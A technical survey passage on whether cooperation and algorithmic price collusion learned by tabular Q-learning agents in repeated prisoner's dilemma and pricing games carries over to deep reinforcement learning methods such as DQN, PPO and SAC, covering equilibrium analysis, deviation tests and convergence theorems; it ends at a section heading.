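# Does cooperation learned by tabular Q-learning carry over to deep reinforcement learning?

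## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the learning algorithms

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. When two such programs repeatedly face a situation where each can gain at the other's expense, they sometimes learn to cooperate without being programmed to. Much of the evidence comes from the simplest form of Q-learning, which keeps its estimates in a table with one entry for every pair of situation and action. Economists study the same behaviour in simulated markets, where cooperation between sellers means high prices and is called collusion. Independently trained pricing agents in these markets end up charging well above the competitive price, though *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) disputes that the threat of punishment keeps prices up. Modern reinforcement learning mostly replaces the table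 with a neural network, and often changes the learning rule as well. It is an open question whether cooperation persists after either change.

### The game

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, set all four payoffs with a single number g between 1 and 2, the incentive to cooperate. Their usual value, g = 1.8, supplies the running example:

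- If both cooperate, each earns 3.6 (that is, 2g).
- If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns the temptation payoff of 3.8 (2 + g) and the lone cooperator earns 1.8 (g).
- If both defect, each earns 2.

In a single round, defecting earns a player 0.2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns 3.8 instead of 3.6 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1.8 against a defector. But if both players defect, each gets 2, when each could have had 3.6 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. If the game is repeated, taking turns exploiting each other also earns less than mutual cooperation, since the two players together get 3.8 + 1.8 = 5.6 per round instead of 7.2.

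Repetition changes the incentives because defecting now can lower later payoffs. Those payoffs are weighted by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a payoff t rounds from now is multiplied by γ^t. A payoff of r in every round, forever, is then worth r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.6, the value in Bertrand and colleagues' tabular experiments, permanent cooperation is worth 9 and permanent defection 5. At γ = 0, only the present round matters, and the incentives are those of the one-round game. The same arithmetic applies to an undiscounted game that continues after each round with probability γ.

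Economists usually interpret γ as the player's patience. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that in reinforcement learning it is often a setting the designer chooses, partly to keep infinite sums finite and help the estimates converge. So when a learner cooperates at one γ and defects at another, the outcome depends partly on the designer's choice.

A player also needs some memory to respond to a defection. The standard minimum is one-round memory, where the player sees only what both players did last round. That gives four situations, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. A deterministic policy picks one action for each situation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies, five of which matter here.

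| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Are two copies in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | Yes, at any γ |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | Yes, if γ is above about 0.11 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | No |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | No |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | Yes, if γ is above 0.125 |

The last column uses a strict definition of equilibrium, subgame perfection, which requires that following the policy be a player's best reply in all four situations, including those the two copies would never reach by themselves. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, list the same three symmetric equilibria as Bertrand and colleagues: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov.

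Tit-for-tat, the classic cooperative strategy, is absent because of what happens after a single defection. Two copies then take turns, one defecting while the other cooperates. The player whose turn it is to retaliate can do so and receive 3.8, 1.8, 3.8 and so on, or forgive and receive 3.6 in every round from then on. Forgiving pays more whenever γ is above 1/9, so the player has no reason to carry out the threat of retaliation. Below 1/9, retaliating pays more, but so does starting the defections in the first place, so the threat doesn't deter them.

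Lose-shift fails for a simpler reason. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 2.8 a round. A player who defects when both were due to cooperate gets 3.8 instead of 3.6. Mutual defection follows in the next round either way, so the player gains 0.2 and loses nothing later. Lose-shift matters only because learners pass through it during training.

### When Pavlov is an equilibrium

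Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. It is also called win-stay, lose-shift, because the player repeats its last move after a good payoff (3.6 or 3.8) and switches after a bad one (1.8 or 2).

Suppose two Pavlov players have been cooperating and one of them considers a single defection. If it stays put, it earns 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 and so on. If it defects, it earns 3.8 now. The moves then differ, so both players defect in the next round and earn 2. The moves now match again, and both go back to cooperating at 3.6. The whole punishment is one bad round. Defecting gains 3.8 − 3.6 = 0.2 today and loses 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 tomorrow, which counts for 1.6γ, so cooperation is the better choice when

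γ > (3.8 − 3.6) / (3.6 − 2) = 0.125.

The comparison is the same after mutual defection, because a Pavlov partner is about to cooperate there too. After CD or DC, the partner is about to defect. Defecting alongside it earns 2 and restores cooperation in the following round, while cooperating earns 1.8 and delays the recovery by a round, so defecting is better at any γ. Checking one-round departures is enough because, by a standard result in game theory, if no single departure increases the discounted return, neither does any longer sequence of departures.

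A threshold of 0.125 is very low. At γ = 0.6, a defector loses 0.96 to the punishment, nearly five times what the defection gained. Results from the g = 1.8 game therefore come from a mild dilemma, in which the payoffs make cooperation easy to sustain. With the payoffs that many textbooks use (5 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 0 for the lone cooperator), the same formula gives a threshold of (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1.

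Always defect is also an equilibrium, at every γ. The derivation doesn't determine which equilibrium a pair of learners will reach, because that depends on how they learn.

### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning estimates, for each situation s and action a, a number Q(s, a): the discounted total that a player can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. With four situations and two actions the table has eight entries. After each round the learner changes one of them:

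Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation the player was in, a the action it took, r the payoff it received and s′ the situation that resulted. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the larger of the two estimates for the new situation, and it serves as the estimate of the payoffs that come later. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward it.

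Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.6, and both players defected last round and defect again now, with Q(DD, D) at 6 and Q(DD, C) somewhat lower. The target is 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6, so Q(DD, D) falls from 6 to 5.96. As long as both players keep defecting, it keeps falling toward 5, the value of permanent defection. The other seven entries do not change.

A learner that always took the action with the higher estimate might never find out that the other one was better. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner occasionally takes the action with the lower estimate, at a rate set by a small parameter ε. Bertrand and colleagues set the probability of taking that action to ε, while Meylahn and Schäfer set it to ε/2, so an ε of 0.1 in Bertrand and colleagues' version gives as much exploration as 0.2 in Meylahn and Schäfer's.

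Exploration also makes Pavlov harder to sustain, because an exploring partner sometimes breaks cooperation by accident. With the running example's payoffs, Bertrand and colleagues' formula for the Q-values gives the equilibrium condition γ(1 − 2ε)(1.6 − 3.6ε) > 0.2. When ε = 0, this reduces to the earlier threshold, γ > 0.125. At γ = 0.6, the condition holds until ε reaches about 0.25.

In a fixed environment, a tabular learner that keeps trying every action in every situation converges to the best policy, given a suitable schedule for the learning rate. This guarantee doesn't apply when two learners play each other, because each one's opponent changes as it learns. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that neither tabular nor deep learners are generally guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in such settings. Proofs therefore need special assumptions. Bertrand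 and colleagues prove that a learner can move from always defect to Pavlov in self-play, where one table chooses for both players. Meylahn and Schäfer give each player its own table.

### Learning with neural networks

A neural network computes its outputs for all situations from the same adjustable weights, so changing the weights to correct one estimate generally shifts other estimates too. This is the basic difference between a deep learner and a tabular one. Sharing weights is useful in a large problem because it lets the learner generalise to situations it has rarely met. In a game with eight table entries, generalising helps little, but correcting one estimate still tends to change others.

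The deep Q-network, or DQN, stays closest to the table. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built it to play video games from screen images. The network takes the situation as input and returns one Q-value for each action. Learning runs in a loop:

1. Choose an action ε-greedily from the network's current estimates.
2. Store the round (situation, action, payoff, next situation) in a memory.
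3. Draw a random batch of rounds from that memory.
4. For each round in the batch, compute the same target as in tabular Q-learning, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
5. Adjust the weights slightly to shrink the squared gap between the targets and the network's estimates.

Steps 2 and 3 are experience replay. Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for using it. The learner can use each round many times. Drawing rounds at random breaks up the strong resemblance between consecutive ones. Averaging over past behaviour weakens the feedback loop in which the current policy determines the next data, which then reinforce that policy. Their memory held the latest million frames, and each batch contained 32. Later versions of DQN add a target network, a separate copy of the network that supplies the targets in step 4. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) explain in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in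 Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this stabilises training because the targets no longer shift with every change of the weights.

Two of these features can have different effects when the environment contains another learner. The replay memory may hold rounds played against an opponent that has since changed its policy. The designer of a Q-table can choose any starting values, but a DQN's first estimates come from random weights, so starting it with deliberately high values takes extra work.

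In policy-gradient methods, the network outputs the probability of each action directly instead of Q-values to compare, and learning raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most widely used version, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO plays a stretch of rounds with the current policy, then scores each action by its advantage. In the simplest case, the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is a learned estimate of how well the player usually does from situation s. A positive advantage means that the action did better than expected. PPO makes several passes over this batch, shifting probability toward actions with positive advantages, then discards the batch and plays again.

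Several passes over the same data can push a policy much too far, so PPO clips the change. Suppose a policy cooperates after DD with probability 0.5 and cooperating there had a positive advantage. With the common clipping range of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in that probability beyond 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 until the next batch. Schulman and colleagues compared versions with and without a limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit.

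PPO explores by sampling actions from its random policy, not through an ε-greedy step. This exploration fades as the action probabilities approach 0 or 1, unless the designer adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. PPO is also on-policy, so it learns only from rounds that its current policy has just played. Q-learning and DQN are off-policy methods, which estimate the value of the greedy policy from rounds played by a more exploratory one. Replacing a table with PPO therefore changes the representation, the learning rule, the data and the exploration all at once.

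Soft actor-critic (SAC) combines elements of DQN and PPO. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) train an actor network, which is the policy, alongside a critic network, which estimates Q-values. (PPO's value estimate V is also a kind of critic, but it rates situations rather than actions.) The actor samples an action from its distribution, and the learner stores the round for replay, as in DQN. On each random batch of stored rounds, the learner moves the critic's estimates toward a target, which is the payoff plus the discounted value of the next situation, and shifts the actor's distribution toward actions that the critic rates highly. It computes the targets using a slowly moving average of the critic's weights.

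The "soft" in SAC refers to a bonus for randomness. SAC maximises payoff plus τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. The temperature τ sets the weight on entropy relative to payoff, and setting τ = 0 gives the ordinary objective. Haarnoja and colleagues also let the algorithm tune τ to keep average entropy near a target. A SAC learner can then behave almost predictably where one action is clearly best and more randomly elsewhere, which a single fixed ε does not allow.

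Frick uses a variant of SAC that drops the discount factor and maximises average profit per period. The choice is partly practical, because if a period lasts half an hour, a discount factor of 0.99 compounds to roughly 10⁻⁷⁷ over a year, and no firm discounts future profits that heavily.

### The pricing game

The repeated pricing game is the prisoner's dilemma with many actions. In each round two sellers set prices simultaneously, buyers respond, and each seller earns its margin times its sales. The version that most of this literature shares comes from work by Calvano and co-authors in 2020. Each seller has a unit cost of 1, and seller 1's sales follow a logit formula:

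sales of seller 1 = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

The 2 is the quality of the product, the 0.25 sets how different buyers consider the two products, and the final 1 represents buyers who purchase nothing. The seller with the lower price gains customers but does not take them all.

At the Nash price, neither seller can increase its profit in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Deng and colleagues put the Nash price at 1.473 and the monopoly price at 1.925, with profits per seller of 0.223 and 0.337 respectively. If these were the only two prices available, a seller who charged 1.473 against a rival at 1.925 would earn about 0.368, and the rival would earn 0.118. The four payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma, with the monopoly price as cooperation and the Nash price as defection.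 A seller free to choose any price could gain even more by defecting, since the best single-round undercut against a rival at 1.925 is a price of about 1.66, which earns about 0.41.

More actions require a much bigger table. Studies with tabular learners typically allow 15 prices, spread from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. With one-round memory, this gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries, compared with eight in the dilemma. The table also doesn't record which prices are close together, so a tabular learner learns nothing about the next price up from an observation at one price. A network can use that closeness, and SAC can also choose from a continuous range of prices.

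Deng and colleagues also run a harsher version in which buyers all go to the cheaper seller, total demand is 1 − p and costs are zero. There the Nash price is 0 and the monopoly price 0.5, with profits of 0 and 0.125. To compare outcomes across such markets, researchers rescale profit into the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Δ is 0 when the sellers earn the one-shot competitive (Nash) profit, 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly would, and negative when they earn less than the Nash profit. In the logit market, an average profit of 0.28 gives Δ = (0.28 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223) = 0.5. A positive Δ does not by itself show that the sellers have learned to cooperate, since two sellers who picked prices at random between the Nash and monopoly levels would also have a Δ well above 0.

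## What counts as learned cooperation and how it is tested

Random pricing alone can produce a positive Δ. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel put its expected value at 0.50 for the usual 15 prices, and at about −0.5 for 15 prices centred on the Nash price. Studies of learned cooperation make three different claims, often without separating them:

- Cooperative payoffs: after training, the agents earn clearly more per round than they would from mutual defection or from Nash prices, and more than random play would give them.
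- Punishment: each agent's later moves depend on what its partner did, and a defection leads to moves that lower the defector's later payoffs.
- Equilibrium: neither agent could raise its discounted payoff by switching to another policy while its partner kept the old one. Subgame perfection requires this in every situation, Nash equilibrium only from where play actually starts.

The policies from the g = 1.8 game show how these can differ. In the table, γ = 0.6 and, except where noted, play starts from mutual cooperation.

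| Policy of both players | Payoff per round | Punishment? | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.6 | No | No |
| Pavlov, with the textbook payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0) | 3 | Yes | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.6 | Yes | Nash only |
| Pavlov | 3.6 | Yes | Subgame perfect |
| Grim trigger, starting from mutual defection | 2 | Yes, but it protects nothing | Subgame perfect |
| Always defect | 2 | No | Subgame perfect |

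Two unconditional cooperators earn as much as two Pavlov players, yet either cooperator could earn 3.8 a round by defecting. Pavlov punishes defection, but with the textbook payoffs the punishment is too weak to deter it.

Cooperative payoffs cannot be an equilibrium in these games without some form of punishment, because a player would always earn more by defecting if its partner's later moves did not depend on what it did. Agents that get high payoffs without punishment are therefore missing a chance to earn more. For this reason, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that a reward-punishment scheme supports. Bertrand and colleagues use the term more broadly, calling any strategy other than always defect collusive, which would include lose-shift.

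### Cooperation without punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study Q-learners that have no memory of the last round. Each keeps just two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting, so its policy cannot respond to what the partner did. Pairs of them can still cooperate most of the time. The cycle is easiest to follow at γ = 0, where each estimate simply tracks the recent payoffs from that action:

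1. Both learners cooperate, and their estimates for cooperation settle near 3.6.
2. Now and then one explores defection and earns 3.8, so its estimate for defection climbs until it is the higher of the two.
3. That learner switches to defecting. Its partner now earns 1.8 from cooperating and soon switches as well.
4. Both earn 2, and the estimate for defection falls quickly. They rarely try cooperation, so that estimate stays close to what cooperating earned while the partner was cooperating too.
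5. The estimate for defection drops below the estimate for cooperation, and both learners go back to cooperating.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It depends on an out-of-date estimate, which more exploration would correct. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports their result that the alternation disappears once ε passes a threshold, and that this threshold rises with g. The payoffs are cooperative, but a learner that cooperates could still gain by defecting. The partner's switch in step 3 hurts the defector, much as a punishment would, but it comes from a change in the partner's estimates. Neither policy contains a response to defection.

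It is also unclear how long such cooperation lasts. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves that, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, only the Nash outcome persists in the long run if exploration is rare but never stops. In the paper's simulations, the time needed to reach that outcome grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor, so an experiment of ordinary length may end before reaching it. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed, while Banchio and Mantegazza let it shrink toward zero. In that limit, a pair that starts out defecting never stops, as Compte (2023) points out in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*.

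A cruder case is a seller that charges the monopoly price whatever its rival does. Den Boer and colleagues note that two such sellers score Δ = 1, the maximum, even though neither would punish a price cut. In the logit market, a rival's best undercut raises the rival's profit and reduces the seller's from 0.337 to about 0.20. Compte makes the same point about unconditional cooperators. An ordinary Q-learner paired with one will eventually discover, by exploring, that defection earns more.

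### The deviation test

Payoffs alone cannot separate these cases from Pavlov, so researchers intervene in the trained policies. Calvano and colleagues developed the procedure for pricing, and it works equally well in the prisoner's dilemma:

1. Train the agents until their policies stop changing, then freeze the policies by switching off learning and exploration.
2. Let the frozen policies play until they settle into a steady pattern, and record the payoffs.
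3. Force one agent to defect or undercut for one round, while its partner follows its own policy.
4. Release the agent, so that both follow their policies again, and record what happens in the following rounds.
5. Add up the deviating agent's discounted payoffs from the forced round onward, and subtract what it would have earned without the deviation.

If the steady pattern is a cycle, the researcher repeats the test from each point of the cycle and averages.

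For two Pavlov players at γ = 0.6, the result is 0.2 − 0.96 = −0.76, the gain from defecting minus the loss from the punishment. For two unconditional cooperators, it is +0.2, because the partner does not react. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners also give +0.2 if the researcher freezes their learning while they are cooperating. If they were still learning, the partner would soon start defecting too, and the result would look like punishment.

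This test alone cannot show that agents have learned to cooperate, because deviations are also unprofitable at the competitive outcome. Two players who always defect can only deviate by cooperating, which immediately lowers the deviator's payoff by 0.2. A seller that cuts its price from the Nash level of 1.473 to 1.40 earns about 0.218 instead of 0.223, even if its rival never reacts. A study could therefore find every deviation unprofitable even though its agents had learned only to compete. The result is informative only together with high payoffs in step 2, and it is clearest when the researcher reports the gain in the forced round separately from the loss afterwards. Punishment explains the restraint only if the immediate gain is positive and the later loss outweighs it. Banerjee (2026) splits the total this way in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*.

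A negative total doesn't establish an equilibrium either, because the test tries one deviation and then returns to the agent's own policy, which may be poor. For example, suppose two players with the textbook payoffs and γ = 0.9 cooperate except after CD (the player cooperated and the partner defected). After a forced defection they take turns defecting, so the deviating player earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 26.3 in total, against 30 for uninterrupted cooperation. Both players therefore pass the test, but one who kept defecting would earn 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, worth about 31.1. Checking for equilibrium requires holding the partner's policy frozen and computing the best possible reply to it. With a table this is a system of linear equations, and Calvano and colleagues ran both this check and the deviation test.

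The direction of the deviation also matters. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward-Punishment Schemes*, found that the tabular sellers of Calvano and colleagues cut their prices after a rival raises its price, as well as after it lowers it. A seller that moves above the shared price already loses profit in that round, so no punishment is needed to deter it. One reading is that the sellers have learned to retreat from any unfamiliar situation rather than to deter undercutting. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that this is still genuine collusion, since grim trigger also punishes price rises, though they admit that it is puzzling for programs that learn by trial and error. Pavlov behaves similarly in the prisoner's dilemma: after DC, when it has defected and its partner has cooperated, it defects again. Punishment in both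 directions is therefore compatible with equilibrium, but the word "punishment" describes such a policy less precisely. Testing price rises as well as cuts, as Banerjee does with deep learners, shows more of how the policy responds to deviations.

### Is the tabular pricing result genuine collusion?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which two sellers with separate Q-tables played the logit pricing game with 15 prices, one-round memory and γ = 0.95. They explored at random at first, then less and less over time. A run ended when neither policy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. In the main set of 1,000 runs, Δ averaged 0.85.

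In the deviation test, the rival responded to an undercut by lowering its own price. From a shared price of 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The deviation was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and typically cost the deviating seller 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. After a small undercut, both sellers priced below that undercut in the next round, which is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

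Calvano and colleagues also tested the same learners in settings where punishment could not work. Without memory, the sellers' profits were only slightly above what rounding to the price grid would produce. At γ = 0.35, which gives future profits little weight, Δ was 0.16. This control complements the deviation test, because learners that price high only when they can remember and give enough weight to future profits are probably not just failing to optimise.

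The evidence for equilibrium was weaker. In about half of the runs, both sellers played best replies in the situations that arose during play. In the other runs they came close, and the average loss from not playing best replies was 0.2 percent across all runs. Runs with best replies in all 225 situations were very rare.

Den Boer and colleagues dispute the conclusion that these learners systematically collude, in a critique since published in *Management Science*. They limit sellers to two prices, Nash and monopoly, which leaves a prisoner's dilemma small enough to identify every equilibrium. Of 1,000 runs, 41 percent ended with both sellers playing Pavlov, 2.4 percent with grim trigger and 3.6 percent with always defect. About 53 percent ended in pairs of policies that were not an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time, which means much of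 the high pricing occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

They also construct a pair of policies that passes the deviation test without being an equilibrium. Seller 1 defects only after DC, and seller 2 defects only after CD. If the researcher forces seller 1 to defect, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, as two Pavlov players would. But seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 defects, so seller 2 could defect forever without being punished. Forcing each seller to deviate in turn would reveal that this pair is not an equilibrium, but the general objection still holds, as the players who cooperate except after CD show.

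The two-price result is good evidence against "systematically", at least in that game. But the 53 percent figure makes that evidence look stronger than it is, because den Boer and colleagues require best replies in all four situations. Two tit-for-tat sellers would count as failures, although at γ = 0.95 neither could gain by abandoning mutual cooperation. The figure is therefore not comparable with that of Calvano and colleagues, who found best replies along the path in half of their runs. Den Boer and colleagues claim only that the price pattern after a forced cut cannot prove that the 15-price sellers collude, not that these sellers fail to collude.

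They also question whether a firm would want such an algorithm. At γ = 0.95, the first 165 rounds account for 99.9 percent of discounted profit, and the sellers are still choosing prices almost entirely at random during those rounds. A high Δ after half a million rounds therefore adds practically nothing to the discounted profit that the sellers supposedly maximise. A rival could also choose a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tried Exp3, a standard method that shifts probability toward prices that have earned high profits and ignores the rival's past prices. They rescaled total discounted profit in the same way as Δ. At γ = 0.9999, two Q-learners each scored 0.49, but a seller that switched to Exp3 scored 0.62 and left the remaining Q-learner with 0.26. So a seller may gain by switching away from Q-learning even if the two trained policies are in equilibrium with each other. This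 is a serious problem for predictions about real markets, but it is little evidence on whether the trained policies punish defection.

The 2023 paper by Calvano and colleagues, subtitled "Genuine or spurious?", responds to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who had found high prices among Q-learners that had no memory or cared only about current profit. It calls high prices genuine collusion if punishment sustains them and spurious if the sellers are missing chances to earn more. Calvano and colleagues first responded to that finding in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), before the critique by den Boer and colleagues appeared, and the 2023 version does not discuss that critique.

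Calvano and colleagues traced the spurious cases to optimistically high initial values, which made memoryless sellers settle well above cost. With random exploration instead, memoryless sellers almost always ended at the lowest price above cost. Sellers with memory and a high discount factor earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit and punished deviations in the deviation test. These results strengthen the case that the 2020 sellers had learned to punish. They also weaken one of the 2020 robustness checks, in which sellers with high initial values and no random exploration colluded "almost perfectly", because high profit under those conditions could be spurious. The 2023 paper does not settle how often the learned policies form an equilibrium.

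On the evidence so far, the tabular Q-learning sellers with 15 possible prices earn cooperative payoffs and usually make undercutting unprofitable, but they reach an exact equilibrium only some of the time.

### Robust to what?

Researchers often describe learned cooperation as robust, but they use the word for at least five different checks. The results of the tabular pricing experiments vary widely from one check to another.

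| What changes | Result in the 2020 experiments by Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Over 1,000 runs, Δ averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.11 |
| Settings | Δ stays between 0.70 and 0.90 over a grid of 10,000 learning and exploration rates, but falls to 0.16 at γ = 0.35 |
| Environment | Δ is 0.64 with three sellers, 0.56 with four, and below 0.60 when a seller enters and leaves at random |
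| Partner | Δ falls from 0.85 to about 0.20 when trained sellers meet new partners |
| Algorithm | Tabular Q-learning throughout |

Repeating a run with new seeds shows only whether the result was luck. A learner that cooperates only at one carefully chosen exploration rate would also pass this test.

Payoffs can stay high even when punishment does not reliably deter deviations. When a seller entered and left the market at random, Δ remained far above zero, but both sellers played best replies along the path in fewer than 10 percent of runs, and a sizeable share of deviations became profitable. Whether the learned strategies form an equilibrium can also be sensitive to the settings. In the two-price game of den Boer and colleagues, making exploration fade 100 times faster cut the share of runs ending in Pavlov or grim trigger from 46 percent to 1 percent.

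The drop with new partners is the largest in the table except for the one at low γ. Each pair of sellers had settled on its own prices and responses to deviations, and these did not match those of a new partner. Calvano and colleagues let the sellers keep learning after the change of partner, with exploration off, and the sellers recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time. To detect both the drop and the recovery, a test has to let learning continue and measure profit soon after the change as well as at the end.

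## How a tabular self-play learner comes to cooperate

Bertrand and colleagues analyze the Q-learning updates to explain how tabular learners reach the outcomes seen in simulations. They study self-play in the prisoner's dilemma with one-round memory, and prove one theorem for a learner that never explores and another for an ε-greedy learner. In both cases, the learner starts out always defecting.

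In the paper's algorithm, the two players are copies of one learner and choose their actions from the same Q-table. Each copy sees the last round from its own side, so if the first cooperated and the second defected, the first looks up CD and the second looks up DC. After every round, the algorithm uses the first copy's payoff to update only the entry that copy just used. Play starts as if both had defected before the first round. The numbers below use the running example, with g = 1.8, γ = 0.6 and a learning rate of α = 0.1, which are also the settings for most of the paper's tabular figures.

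### The three phases

According to the first theorem, a learner that never explores and has suitable starting values moves from always defect to lose-shift, then to Pavlov, and stays there.

| Phase | Policy | What both copies do | Entries that change | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always defect | Defect every round | Q(DD, D) falls toward 5 | Q(DD, D) drops below Q(DD, C) |
| 2 | Lose-shift | Alternate between cooperating and defecting | Q(DD, C) moves toward 7.5 and Q(CC, D) toward 6.5 | Q(CC, D) drops below Q(CC, C) |
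| 3 | Pavlov | Cooperate every round | Q(CC, C) rises toward 9 | Nothing |

In phase 1, both copies defect, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection (DD) falls toward 5, the value of permanent defection. The estimate for cooperating after DD stays where it was, because the learner never cooperates. If that estimate is above 5, the estimate for defecting eventually drops below it, and the greedy action after DD switches to cooperation. The switch happens because defecting returned less than estimated, before the learner has any evidence that cooperating gives a good return.

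Both copies now cooperate and earn 3.6. But the greedy action after mutual cooperation (CC) is still defection, so in the next round both defect, earn 2 and return to DD. This pattern, lose-shift, repeats every two rounds. Defecting after CC therefore leads to payoffs of 2, 3.6, 2, 3.6 and so on, worth (2 + 0.6 × 3.6)/(1 − 0.6²) = 6.5. The estimate for defecting after CC moves toward 6.5, while the estimate for cooperating there doesn't change. If the estimate for cooperating is above 6.5, the greedy action after CC also switches to cooperation.

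The policy is now Pavlov. The copies cooperate after DD and again after CC, so after one more visit to DD they cooperate in every round. The estimate for cooperating after CC climbs toward 9, the value of permanent cooperation, while the estimate for defecting there stays fixed, and no entry in the table can change the policy again.

Grim trigger is also an equilibrium at these settings, but the learner can't settle on it. Two copies playing grim trigger keep defecting once they are in DD, so Q(DD, D) falls as in phase 1. When Q(DD, D) drops below Q(DD, C), the policy changes directly from grim trigger to Pavlov.

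Each phase takes time roughly proportional to 1/α, so a learner with a tenth of the learning rate goes through the same sequence about ten times more slowly. In phase 1, for example, each update multiplies the distance between Q(DD, D) and 5 by 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.96 here.

### The conditions on the starting values

The three long-run values in this account (5 for permanent defection, 6.5 for alternation that begins with defection, and 9 for permanent cooperation) also set the theorem's conditions. Besides starting from a table that prescribes defection everywhere, the learner must satisfy:

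1. Q(DD, C) is above 5.
2. Q(DD, C) is below 6.5, Q(CC, C) is above 6.5, and Q(DD, D) is below Q(CC, C).
3. Q(CC, C) is below 9.

So the value of cooperating must start between 5 and 6.5 after mutual defection, and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual cooperation. For other payoffs and discount factors, the boundaries 5, 6.5 and 9 become P/(1 − γ), (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) and R/(1 − γ), where P is the payoff for mutual defection, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and γ is the discount factor.

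The first condition makes the first flip possible. A learner whose estimates all start near zero would fail it, because Q(DD, D) would rise toward 5 instead of falling, and nothing would lead the learner to cooperate. The second condition makes Q(CC, D) fall below Q(CC, C) and, until then, keeps the learner from going back to defecting after DD. The third ensures that permanent cooperation is worth more than the learner's estimate of it, so that Q(CC, C) rises once cooperation begins. If Q(CC, C) started above 9, it would fall during phase 3 and could drop back below Q(CC, D).

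These are optimistic initial values, in reinforcement learning terms. When both copies always defect, cooperating once after DD and then going back to defecting is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, so a starting value of 6 is optimistic, though it is pessimistic compared with the 9 that the copies could earn by cooperating permanently. The estimate for the untried action only needs to be higher than the level to which the estimate for the action in use will fall.

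A poster by Bertrand and colleagues reports results for three sets of starting values. With none of the conditions satisfied, the learner kept defecting. With only the first satisfied, it left always defect but then alternated between always defect and lose-shift. With all of them satisfied, it reached Pavlov. It is easy to construct starting values that stop the learner short of Pavlov. If Q(DD, C) starts at 6 and Q(CC, C) at 5.5, with each estimate for defecting slightly higher, the learner switches from always defect to lose-shift, but Q(CC, D) never falls to 5.5. The learner then plays lose-shift forever and averages 2.8 a round.

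The mechanism also relies on the table storing each action's estimate separately. While one action's estimate falls, the other's must stay the same or fall more slowly. In a neural network, the same update may lower both, which could delay or prevent the flip.

### One run by hand

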